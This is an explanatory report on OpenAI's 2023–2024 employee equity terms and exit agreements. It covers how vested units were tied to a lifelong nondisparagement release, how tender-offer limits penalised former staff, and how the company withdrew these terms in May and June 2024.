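# Equity clawbacks and nondisparagement agreements as loyalty instruments at AI developers

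## How staff at a private AI company are paid, and what they sign when they leave

In early 2024, employees who resigned from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, were asked to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Anyone who declined risked losing equity (a stake in the company) that they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Piper (2024) made the terms public that May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She also reported that one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing.

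A loyalty instrument is a benefit or threat that makes a person's wealth depend on staying, keeping silent or supporting those in charge. A pension that grows with years of service is a mild one. OpenAI's exit terms were a stronger one, partly because its staff receive much of their pay as equity and partly because that equity is hard to turn into cash.

### Equity and vesting

Technology start-ups pay staff in salary and equity, and at OpenAI the equity is often the larger part. Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026) describes that average, at a company of about 4,000 people, as the highest of any technology start-up in history. A few very large grants can raise an average, so the typical employee may get much less. The National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) gives a range of $4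 million to $15 million in equity for senior AI leaders at fast-growing companies.

The employer grants the stake at the start, but the employee earns it in portions by staying, which is called vesting. The usual schedule takes four years and begins with a one-year "cliff" (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). A quarter of the grant vests at once in month twelve, so a person who leaves in month eleven gets nothing. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for the holding company that handled staff equity, followed that pattern and spread the other three quarters evenly over the next 36 months. OpenAI dropped the cliff in late 2025.

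By the time a portion of equity vests, the employee has done the work it pays for, so staff think of vested equity as wages. According to the news site Vox, they tend to assume that a company can no more take it back than it can take back last year's salary. But unlike salary, which is in the employee's own bank account, vested equity in a private company is an entry in the company's records, held on contract terms that the employee accepted on joining and may never have read closely. If those terms let the company cancel vested equity, the conflict between the contract and what the employee believes they own can go unnoticed for years.

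### Why a private stake needs a permitted sale

Someone with vested Google shares can sell them on any trading day. OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange. Anthropic's didn't either before the company went public; Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported its listing in November 2026. A researcher at an unlisted company may hold $2 million of vested equity and still have only a salary to pay the rent.

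Private marketplaces for such stakes exist, but the National Law Review describes them as thin relative to the equity outstanding. The 2023 agreement also barred holders from transferring any part of a stake without OpenAI's consent, and a transfer without consent was void as against the company. Some of the restrictions have ordinary legal reasons unrelated to former employees' opinions. For instance, the agreement barred transfers that would have taken the company past 2,000 holders of record or made it a "publicly traded partnership" for tax purposes.

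Staff wait for a tender offer, a sale of holders' units to investors that the company organises or approves. The company or its manager finds or accepts the buyers, sets a price and a date, and decides who may sell and how much. Sellers then offer their units and the investors pay them, so the company receives no new money. Under OpenAI's 2023 agreement, the manager chose the number of units, the price, the timing, the sellers and the purchasers.

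The sums OpenAI staff receive from selling shares have grown sharply. The Information reported an early round in which investors bought shares from staff at a price that valued the company at about $27 billion. Fortune (2024) reported a sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank in late 2024, when OpenAI was valued at $157 billion. It was open to roughly 400 current and former employees who had held their stakes for more than two years, at $210 a share. In October 2025, more than 600 people sold a total of $6.6 billion in shares, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 sellers reached it. The Greek site Insider.gr reported a further sale of about $7 billion in 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, in *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε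 την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO*.

Former employees sold shares alongside current ones, but only when OpenAI allowed it and in the amounts it allowed. This control over sales leaves the holder's equity intact on paper, but it can hurt a person who needs the money almost as much as cancellation would, at least until the company lists its shares.

### Profit participation units

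In early 2024, OpenAI's staff held stakes with capped returns rather than ordinary shares. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise capital. OpenAI (2019) announced that investors and employees could earn a return on their stakes up to a cap, and that everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the sum invested, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

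OpenAI gave staff profit participation units (PPUs), which were capped claims on future profits, instead of shares. It negotiated caps with each partner separately, and the National Law Review notes that OpenAI never published the caps on staff awards.

Employees did not hold the claim directly, either. Their units were in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which had matching units in Aestas, LLC. OpenAI GP managed Aestas, and the nonprofit owned and controlled OpenAI GP. *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces how the nonprofit's board used OpenAI GP to control the whole group, as general partner of one company and manager of another. The paper describes the purpose as keeping charitable aims ahead of profit.

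The first page of the Aestas agreement warned that the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could reinvest all its cash flow without owing the members anything. In 2019 OpenAI had also reserved decisions on payouts for board members who held no stake. A person could therefore hold PPUs for a decade and receive no income from them. The large sums that the press has reported staff receiving came from tender offers, so the manager's list of permitted sellers mattered more than the profit formula.

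OpenAI replaced the units with ordinary, uncapped equity in its October 2025 restructuring. Since January 2026 it has granted restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver ordinary shares when set conditions are met.

### Four exit documents

Vox once called OpenAI's exit agreement an "NDA", a term many people use loosely. The agreement contained several different promises, and a person can be bound by one without being bound by the others.

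A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal specified information. If a company has kept its test results confidential, an NDA would forbid a former employee to say, "The test ran for three days and the model failed four tasks out of ten," but it would still let her say, "I think the people running this company are careless."

A nondisparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even truthfully and without revealing secrets. American defamation law covers only false statements, so the agreement restricts speech that the law would otherwise allow. OpenAI's exit papers (OpenAI, 2024) listed "disparaging" and "derogatory" statements alongside defamatory ones, provided the speaker made them in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation.

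In a general release, a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, usually for anything that happened up to the date of signing. An employee who signs one can no longer expect a court to hear a claim for last year's unpaid bonus. The release does not restrict speech, so it would not stop the employee from telling a newspaper that the bonus was never paid. The law does not let people waive some claims, and OpenAI's release made an exception for these, including workers' compensation claims.

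A separation agreement is a contract that sets the terms of an employee's departure. It often offers severance pay in return for a signature, and it may contain any or all of the other three as clauses. If Ruth's agreement had a clause keeping its terms secret, she could not tell a friend that she had been offered six months' pay to sign it. OpenAI's secrecy clause allowed a departing employee to discuss the terms with a spouse or domestic partner, parents, children, a lawyer, an accountant and a tax adviser, but not with a sister.

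OpenAI put all of these terms into one document under the heading "General Release". The 2023 agreement had made vested units depend on a general release of claims. It did not mention a promise to avoid criticism, but it required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". Because the document had only one signature line, an employee who was willing to give up the right to sue could not sign without also giving up the right to criticize the company.

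### Three meanings of "clawback"

Coverage of the affair used the word "clawback", which has at least three meanings in discussions of pay.

In US securities regulation, "clawback" means the recovery of executive bonuses. When a listed company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any incentive pay its executive officers received above what they would have received under the corrected figures. The rule protects shareholders and does not apply to researchers or unlisted companies.

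People also use "clawback" to describe a departing employee's loss of unvested equity. The company isn't taking back anything the employee has earned, because the employee has not yet met the condition for receiving the equity. Nearly everyone who accepts a start-up's offer knows they will lose unvested equity if they leave early.

The dispute over OpenAI's exit papers was about cancelling vested equity, which an employee has already worked the full period to earn. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to do this was "egregious and unusual". Piper similarly said that NDAs are common in Silicon Valley, but putting vested equity at risk to obtain one is not. Neither cites a count of contracts. Most start-up equity agreements are private, so "unusual" is the judgement of people who see many of them, and similar clauses may exist, unused, in agreements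 that no one has leaked.

### From grant to sale

The figures below for Ruth's case are invented and ignore tax and the profit cap, but the rules are those of OpenAI's 2023 agreement.

An employee joins with a grant of 4,800 units at a paper value of $100 each, or $480,000. The company chose both the size of the grant and its vesting schedule, since the agreement let it set different vesting terms for any individual. If the company dismisses her in month eleven, she keeps no units. In month twelve, 1,200 units vest, and another 100 vest each month after that.

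In month 30, the manager announces a tender offer at $300 a unit. Ruth has 3,000 vested units, worth $900,000 at that price. The manager could have chosen not to hold a sale, or excluded her from it. Each holder may sell 1,000 units, so she receives $300,000 and keeps 2,000. She would like to sell the rest to a friend, but she needs the company's consent, and it refuses.

She resigns in month 36. Another 600 units have vested since the sale, so she holds 2,600 vested units, worth $780,000 at the last price. She forfeits the remaining 1,200 unvested units on her last day. All of this is ordinary start-up practice.

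Ruth then has 60 days to sign a general release in a form the company accepts. If she does not, her 2,600 vested units fall to zero as of the day she left, and she must return any profits the company has distributed to her since then. The company also had the power to remove a person and cancel all their units, vested or not, if it determined in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests.

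If she signs, she has a right to any payouts but no vote. She can't inspect the books, except by paying an accountant to check that she has received what she is owed. The company can buy her out at any time, in cash, at fair market value. If it redeems her 2,600 units at a fair price of $300 each and the next tender offer, a year later, is at $900, she misses out on $1.56 million.

The company may instead let her keep her units but exclude her from that tender offer, and it could still truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Her account would show 2,600 units worth $2.34 million at the new price, but she would have no buyer for them.

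## The OpenAI exit documents: what they demanded and who signed them

In the week of 13 May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned. Leike first announced his departure with only the words "I resigned", and former colleagues who might have explained the departures kept quiet. On 17 May Piper reported that one reason for their silence was that OpenAI had been getting departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise itself secret. By 22 May she had hundreds of pages of leaked company documents. Vox published the most important of them and later added three versions of the exit forms.

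In its holding company's agreement of 10 April 2023, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a release to keep their vested units. It reminded each departing employee of this condition in a letter, then supplied a release that included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.

### The letter and the 60 days

A resigning employee received a letter confirming her last day, with instructions about her laptop and health insurance. In the middle of it, OpenAI told her that she had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep any vested units. It cited section 4 of her unit grant agreement, the contract under which she had received the units. OpenAI also declared her a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company as of her last day, which started the 60-day period and allowed the company to buy her out at any time.

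The letter did not mention criticism. OpenAI's 2023 agreement called for a release of claims about matters up to the time of withdrawal, and it listed rights that the release could not reduce, including the right to complain about anything the company did after the person left. An employee who read these documents carefully on joining would have expected to give up lawsuits about the past, but would have had no reason to expect a limit on what she could say about OpenAI twenty years later.

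The release did have to be acceptable to the company, and OpenAI acted as if that condition let it add any terms it liked. On that reading, vested units were never secure, because the company could have demanded anything in return for them. The condition may instead have let OpenAI settle only the wording of an ordinary release, in which case the promise of silence went beyond what employees had agreed to.

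### Payment in units already earned

A contract normally needs "consideration", meaning that each side gives the other something, such as severance pay in return for a signature. In paragraph 1 of the General Release, OpenAI offered only to let the employee keep the units that had vested by her last day, which were already part of her earnings. In paragraph 2, she agreed that this was the whole payment. Piper wrote in Vox that she grasped how serious the story was when she read that clause.

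Signing also changed the basis of a person's claim to her units. Before signing, Ruth, the invented employee, held her 2,600 vested units because she had worked for three years. In paragraph 2, she would agree that she had no right to any OpenAI equity except what paragraph 1 let her keep, and that this right depended on the release staying in force. Paragraph 2 also defined "payment" to include equity, so if OpenAI established that she had broken the agreement, paragraph 11 let it recover her equity along with any other payments it had made to her under the agreement.

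Signing made equity that employees had already earned as pay conditional on their silence. Those who signed before the 60-day deadline to protect their equity could still lose it, because the company could reclaim it if they ever broke that silence.

A former employee who breached the agreement would have risked more than losing her units. OpenAI could claim damages and ask for an order to stop the speech. A private arbitrator in San Francisco would decide the dispute, with no judge or jury. Each side would pay half the arbitrator's costs, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees too. A former researcher who wanted to publish criticism had to weigh these risks, even if she thought a court would side with her.

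### What a signer could no longer say

In paragraph 14, the former employee promises not to disparage OpenAI. OpenAI made no matching promise about the employee. The employee's promise has no end date, so it effectively lasts for life, though the paragraph doesn't use those words. It covers statements about OpenAI's officers, directors, lawyers, affiliates and equity holders as well as the company. Read literally, it prohibits a former employee from attacking one of OpenAI's investors in a way reasonably calculated to hurt OpenAI's own reputation.

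The employee also agreed not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with current or prospective employees, suppliers and investors. OpenAI did not define interference, so advising a friend to turn down a job there might have counted.

Paragraph 12 restricted facts as well as opinions. It covered confidential business information, such as "staffing", "practices" and "philosophies". Someone who wanted to say that OpenAI put too few people on safety work had to worry about violating this paragraph even if she said it politely.

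The agreement made some exceptions. The employee could file a charge with a state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigation, though she gave up any money the case might bring her. She kept the rights that workers cannot waive under federal labour law, including the right to act together with co-workers. She could speak about sexual harassment unless she was the accused. She could obey a court order, but had to tell OpenAI's human resources department about it promptly. None of these exceptions clearly covered the most likely kind of criticism, such as an interview or a blog post about whether OpenAI was being careful enough.

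The employee also gave up a broad set of legal claims, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, so far as the law allowed. She waived a section of the California Civil Code that normally preserves claims a person doesn't know about when signing a release.

The agreement also had a secrecy clause, which applied "now and forever". According to Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would have broken it. The version quoted here is slightly narrower, since it covers the agreement's terms and the money, so saying "I signed some exit papers" would arguably have been safe. But a person who said "I can't criticise OpenAI, because I promised not to" would have revealed a term, so she could not explain her silence. If she told her mother and her mother told a neighbour, OpenAI could hold her responsible for her mother's disclosure too.

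### Powers held in reserve

The 2023 agreement gave OpenAI other powers over a person's units. The company could cut a member's vested equity to zero at its discretion, but only after removing them from membership on particular grounds. The important ones were "Cause" and a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be materially adverse to the company. The others were more technical, such as having acquired a stake in breach of the transfer rules. OpenAI could also remove members simply because they no longer worked there, but it could not cancel their equity on that ground. The power was therefore narrower than Vox reported when it wrote that OpenAI could, at its "sole and absolute discretion", cancel the vested equity of any employee it dismissed.

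The "materially adverse" ground was still broad, and OpenAI decided what fell under it. Cancellation was also retroactive. If an employee gave a damaging interview in January and OpenAI removed her for it in June, her units would count as zero from January, and she would owe the company any distributions she had received since then. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have used the same power on someone who had already left, because its own letter had withdrawn her from membership.

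OpenAI's power over sales was simpler. The clause on tender offers listed no grounds for exclusion, so the company could leave someone out without finding harm or misconduct.

### Seven days to sign

The letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but under its paragraph 24 the General Release became void if the employee did not sign within seven days. Vox reviewed two cases in which OpenAI sent documents with the seven-day deadline. An employee who missed it still had 53 days under the letter, but no valid release to sign unless OpenAI chose to send another. Employees could not draft their own, because the release had to be acceptable to the company.

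One former employee asked for another week to review the documents, and an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that the company was "just doing things by the book". A week is very little time to find a lawyer who understands unusual partnership units and a long release. Yet in paragraph 9, anyone who signed the form declared that they were doing so without duress and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

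Most departing employees signed. One man, whom Vox did not name, refused the first agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its argument, telling him in later documents that if he did not sign, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other opportunities to sell his equity. It presented this as company policy. He called what he faced on leaving a "legal retaliation toolbox".

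OpenAI did not explain the switch, but the 2023 agreement suggests a reason. To cancel his units, the company would have had to argue that a "general release" could include a promise of silence, and a lawyer could contest that. Excluding him from sales required no such argument and left him with his units.

When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. The reply covered people who join a competitor, but not those who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out. It also did not emerge who had authorised the warning to the man with the lawyer.

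The evidence for the pressure comes from a few cases, and people who take their papers to a reporter are likely to have a grievance, so the emails can't show how often OpenAI refused extra time. The evidence for the terms is broader, because OpenAI called the form its "standard departure paperwork" and its representative had told an employee that the condition on equity applied to everyone.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

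Kokotajlo, a researcher, had resigned by 18 April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems generally smarter than humans. He left without signing the exit papers.

In an online discussion of Kokotajlo's departure, someone who hoped to raise money to compensate him asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo answered that the equity was hard to value but had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another participant asked what the percentage meant, he confirmed that the family had only $15 left for every $85 it gave up. He added that the family was doing fine and that nobody should worry about them.

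Some readers thought he must mean unvested equity. One explained that a company normally offers departing employees extra severance for signing and leaves their vested equity alone. The mistake was reasonable, since few people outside OpenAI had seen its terms and those who had signed them could not correct it.

Kokotajlo refused to sign because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future. He wrote that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and that he was a bit scared of media attention. Refusing spared him new obligations, but he still wasn't free to say everything because he remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

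He was also unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it, and others debated the question. Someone who wants to do good could sign, sell the equity and donate the money, and it isn't obvious that one researcher's freedom to criticise is worth more than a donation of that size. The main reply was that a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI ought to rule a person out of policy work or leadership in AI safety, because nobody could tell whether that person's silence about the company meant anything. Someone likely to do that kind of work would therefore have given up more by signing than it first appears.

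In June 2024 he used the freedom he had paid for and joined a group of current and former staff in criticising OpenAI in the New York Times. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him as saying that people at the company "are recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. The group also complained about the nondisparagement agreements.

By OpenAI's account, Kokotajlo kept his units. Piper had reported on 17 May that he had to surrender the equity, which is how he understood his position at the time. On 22 May, Vox published a statement in which OpenAI said it had never taken away vested equity and never would, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". OpenAI repeated this in a memo to former staff as it released most of them from their nondisparagement obligations. Both accounts can be true, because anyone who left after about 23 March still had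 time on 22 May to sign within the 60 days allowed. If Kokotajlo left in April, as seems likely, OpenAI dropped the threat before his deadline. The claim that he kept the units rests on OpenAI's word, not on a record of his account, and it doesn't establish whether he has been able to sell any.

### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. Her sources said that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

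On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology. He repeated that the company had never clawed back vested equity and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been there. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He also said the team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month and invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

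The claim that OpenAI never cancelled any equity may well be true, but it shows very little, because a company has no need to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "The team did catch this ~month ago". He wrote that the long delay in catching it "is on me". OpenAI has also said that it found the problem earlier, in February 2024, with the rewriting to follow in April. On either account, the company seems to have kept using the form after it noticed the problem, since one version signed by a senior executive is dated 29 April.

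The published papers carry the names of four senior people.

| Document | Date | Signatory and role | What it provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of Aestas, LLC | 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive (three signatures) | Vested units fall to zero without a release within 60 days |
| Letter to a resigning employee | 2024 (day blacked out) | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people; Jason Kwon, as general counsel | Sign within 60 days to keep vested units |
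| General Release | 2024 (one version 29 April) | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Vested units as the only payment for signing |

Altman signed the OpenAI agreement for both sides, once for the manager of the holding company and twice, under a power of attorney, for its members.

Gizmodo wrote that the leaked documents suggested Altman did know about the threat, but his signature doesn't establish that. It commits the company, makes him responsible for what the document contains, and shows that he had the chance to read it. It cannot show that he read the clause on releases on page 51, or that he remembered it a year later.

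Several facts make it believable that Altman didn't know. The agreement runs to more than 50 pages and restated an earlier version, and by Kwon's account the provision was already four years old. Altman's name does not appear on the exit forms, which were the subject of his apology. He could have known that the holding company's contract called for a release without knowing that his staff were giving departing employees a week to sign away their right to criticise the company.

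There is also good reason to doubt Altman. Year after year, nearly all the employees who left OpenAI promised for life not to criticise it, and the company paid them nothing for the promise. People don't usually agree to that for free, so if Altman knew about the promises, he had an obvious reason to ask what the company was giving in return. In his apology of 18 May, he denied knowing about "this" without making clear whether he meant only the threat to equity or also the demand for silence. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the agreement without his knowledge, and did not respond when Vox asked whether his statements contradicted his signature.

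The documents are stronger evidence of what the other signatories knew. The letter is short, and the sentence about losing vested units is in plain English. Yoon ran the department that handled departures, and Kwon signed as the company's chief lawyer. Lightcap's form set out the exchange in its first numbered paragraph. An assistant may have added these signatures to a stack of routine papers, but knowing what such papers contained was much more a part of their jobs than of Altman's. Kwon's message is easier to reconcile with his signature if "catch" meant noticing that the clause was indefensible rather than that it existed.

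The form has some marks of a template. OpenAI left two numbered paragraphs blank, paragraph 11 refers to a non-competition obligation that the form doesn't contain, and the text repeatedly mentions "portfolio companies", a term more typical of an investment firm. This is consistent with a lawyer adapting someone else's harsh release and busy executives signing it. But the paragraph that offers vested units as payment must have been written for OpenAI, because it refers to the company's own units and grant agreements. The identity of whoever wrote that paragraph is still not public.

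### Markov's declaration and the Musk trial

The accusation against Altman appeared in a court filing in April 2025, when twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit challenging OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. One of them, Todor Markov, attached a three-page declaration. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the nondisparagement agreements and how involved he was in them.

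According to Futurism, Markov said that Altman told staff at an all-hands meeting about the clause that he had not known it existed, and that Vox then published the papers with Altman's signature. Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying to employees about other important matters too, including the company's commitment to safety.

Markov was in a position to report what Altman told the staff. By his account, Altman denied knowing that the clause existed, which is broader than the public apology's "i did not know this was happening". But Markov called the denial a lie because of the same signature that everyone else had seen, and he offered no email or conversation in which Altman discussed the clause beforehand. By then Markov also worked for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which is a reason for some caution about his judgement of Altman's character, though less so about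 his account of a meeting that many other people attended.

Nobody cross-examined him on it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, saying it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions.

The case went to trial in April 2026. Altman's honesty about the exit papers might have come up there, but the testimony does not appear to have produced anything new about them. Press coverage focused on Musk's donations, Microsoft's investment and the use of OpenAI's models by Musk's AI company. On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide what Altman had known.

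## What OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew, and what still ties pay to staying

OpenAI had four powers over people who left. It could cancel their vested units, hold them to nondisparagement agreements, decide whether they could sell and how much, and buy them out against their will. It gave up most of these powers in two steps in May and June 2024, on different terms for each.

| Power | What OpenAI gave up | What it kept | Form |
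|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | Any future cancellation | Nothing, on the memo's wording | Memo to former staff, 23 May 2024 |
| Enforcing silence | Most former employees' nondisparagement promises | Mutual agreements and confidentiality duties | Same memo, and emails with varying wording |
| Control over sale | Lower limits for former staff, separate treatment of people at competitors | The choice of whether and when to hold a sale, and priority for current staff | Policy document, June 2024 |
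| Forced repurchase | Buying people out at "fair market value" | The clause itself, until OpenAI revised its contracts | Same policy document |

### The memo of 23 May 2024

Six days after Piper's first report, OpenAI wrote to its former employees and shared the memo with current ones. CNBC saw the memo, and NBC Los Angeles carried its report. OpenAI told each recipient that they "may have been informed" that they had to sign a general release to keep their vested units. This wording understated OpenAI's role, since the company itself had told them so. OpenAI then promised that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units," whether or not the person had signed.

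The promise not to cancel any vested units went further than dropping the threat in the exit papers, because it also rules out the other grounds for cancellation in the 2023 agreement, including the "materially adverse" one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the promise as covering people who spoke out about the company, who had the most reason to worry about that ground.

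OpenAI conceded less on nondisparagement. It wrote that it would not enforce nondisparagement or nonsolicitation terms (the latter typically bar former employees from recruiting old colleagues). A spokesperson said the company would remove the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing nondisparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". According to Bloomberg, the release covered a majority of past employees. Kwon apologised for "the distress this has caused great people".

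Confidentiality duties stayed in force, which limited what released employees could say. Several of the people affected commented on *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. One of them, apparently Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed the general release when she left. She pointed out that confidentiality agreements already prohibit any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so the nondisparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. On her account, a released employee could comment freely on OpenAI's public conduct but still could not describe what had happened in a meeting.

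### Whether a notice is enough

Former staff compared their emails from OpenAI and found that the wording differed. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". A person who had worked there in 2017, before staff held equity, got an email "releasing" them only from any nondisparagement and nonsolicitation provision.

The first version covered the whole agreement, including its secrecy clause, but only stated an intention, which the company could change. The second ended two obligations outright but left the secrecy clause in force. The 2017 employee noticed that they were now free to criticise OpenAI but could not say that OpenAI had released them, because that would reveal that the promise had existed. They asked the human resources department for permission to mention it, and said nothing in public until the department agreed.

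Barnes could not tell what legal effect an email from one party had, because the agreement she had signed allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) argued in *OpenAI Fallout* that, as he understood the law, the promise would not bind OpenAI without a new agreement, because the company had received nothing in return and it was unclear whether whoever wrote the statement had authority to make it. He predicted that no signed agreements would follow.

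This matters less in practice than on paper, because OpenAI would have to bring the case and persuade an arbitrator that its written assurance to the defendant, which it had also confirmed to the national press, was not binding. Courts sometimes hold a party to a promise that others have reasonably relied on, even if the party received nothing in return. Barnes had also received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and she thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would go completely against OpenAI's interests. But OpenAI could easily have provided a countersigned release, which would have spared a cautious person from weighing any of this before publishing.

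It was also unclear at first how many people had received an email. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreement, and only five had publicly reported a release. It suggested that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone, and invited people to say publicly that they were free, so that the silence of those still bound would be noticeable.

Piper disagreed in the comments. All of the half-dozen or so former employees she had spoken to before the memo had since told her they had been released, as had many others. The only people she knew of who had signed after 2019 and received no email had mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get the email, but in every case she knew of, they could get a release by writing to human resources. She also expected that anyone OpenAI had skipped would have contacted her anonymously.

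People who talk to reporters are not a random sample, and anyone still bound had a reason to keep quiet. Piper's evidence is still better than the count of five public announcements. Released employees may not want to join a public controversy, or may have little to criticise, so there would probably be few announcements even if nearly everyone had received the email. The doubters' argument is stronger for people who went on to work in AI policy or safety testing. That work depends on being able to judge OpenAI openly, so they had more reason than most to say they had been released.

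### The people with mutual agreements

In a mutual nondisparagement agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Most departing staff received a standard form that bound only them, so a mutual version suggests the person had enough standing to negotiate. Piper named Sutskever as one of these people and thought Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, were probably in the same position. A former employee guessed the mutual agreements covered those founders and perhaps a few other senior people.

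OpenAI gave no reason for the exception in its statement. The company may not have wanted to release an employee from a promise while staying bound by its own, but it could have offered to cancel both promises or released the employee anyway.

If Piper is right about who belongs to this small group, the release freed hundreds of researchers and engineers but left out some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI made its most important decisions.

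### Who could sell, and how much

The memo did not mention tender offers. OpenAI had promised never to cancel these people's units, but they still needed its permission to sell them. Mowshowitz called this the company's "ace in the hole" and advised former staff to sell everything at the next opportunity.

CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars*, published on 11 June 2024, reported that OpenAI had held three rounds of equity sales, in mid-2021, from April to June 2023, and from November 2023 to March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two of the rounds, the limit was $2 million for a former employee and $10 million for a current one.

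Suppose two colleagues each had $20 million of vested units, and one resigned before two such rounds. She could sell $4 million in total, while the colleague who stayed could sell all $20 million. She kept her remaining units, but turning them into cash depended on future sales that OpenAI might not hold. The lower limit therefore worked as a penalty for leaving, even for people who had signed everything.

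OpenAI treated people who had joined a competitor as a third group. They did not take part in the tender offer and had to sell in separate transactions to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

The company explained in an internal document that it handled former staff separately to avoid delaying sales for current employees, and to find out how much current employees wanted to sell before it committed to terms for former staff. It said it excluded people at competitors because the law requires a company to share certain information with every buyer and seller in the same tender offer. In earlier rounds, that information had included detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft.

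The worry about competitors is reasonable, since a company would not want to send its unpublished accounts to someone at a rival firm. That explains why former staff had a separate sale, but not why it was smaller. The wish to serve current staff first could explain why former staff waited, and perhaps why they got less when investors' money ran short, but it is a weak argument for a fixed limit of one-fifth. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI was playing hardball, but was far from the only company to do so with private shares.

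Former employees had been asking about this for weeks. One wrote to OpenAI in late May to ask whether it would exclude anyone from a tender "under any circumstances", and if so, which ones. He had received no answer when CNBC published its report. Another, who had resigned in early June, told colleagues on the company's internal chat that after hearing the leadership's explanations, "my trust in them has been completely broken".

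OpenAI told CNBC on 10 June that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". Its May reply to Vox had not included the words "or what they signed at departure". The assurance still covered only the price, and only "eligible" people. Even a former employee with a $2 million sale limit had sold at the same price as everyone else.

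OpenAI changed the policy about a week later. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* described a new document that OpenAI had posted in the software it uses to administer equity. Current and former employees would have the same sales limit, and former employees at competitors would join the official tender on the same terms as other former staff.

OpenAI kept one preference for current staff, who would come first if holders wanted to sell more stock than investors had agreed to buy. Suppose investors will buy $1 billion of stock, current staff offer $900 million and former staff offer $400 million. If OpenAI applies the priority strictly, current staff sell everything they offered, and former staff sell $100 million, a quarter of what they offered. If investors will buy the full $1.3 billion, the priority has no effect.

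The new terms, as CNBC reported them, also did not resolve the question from late May. Setting the same limit for all sellers protects former staff as a group, but it does not prevent OpenAI from excluding an individual from a sale. OpenAI had warned at least one man who refused to sign that this could happen to him.

Some evidence suggests that the new policy took effect. Fortune reported that OpenAI loosened its rules for the sale to SoftBank in December 2024, after criticism that earlier rounds had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors.

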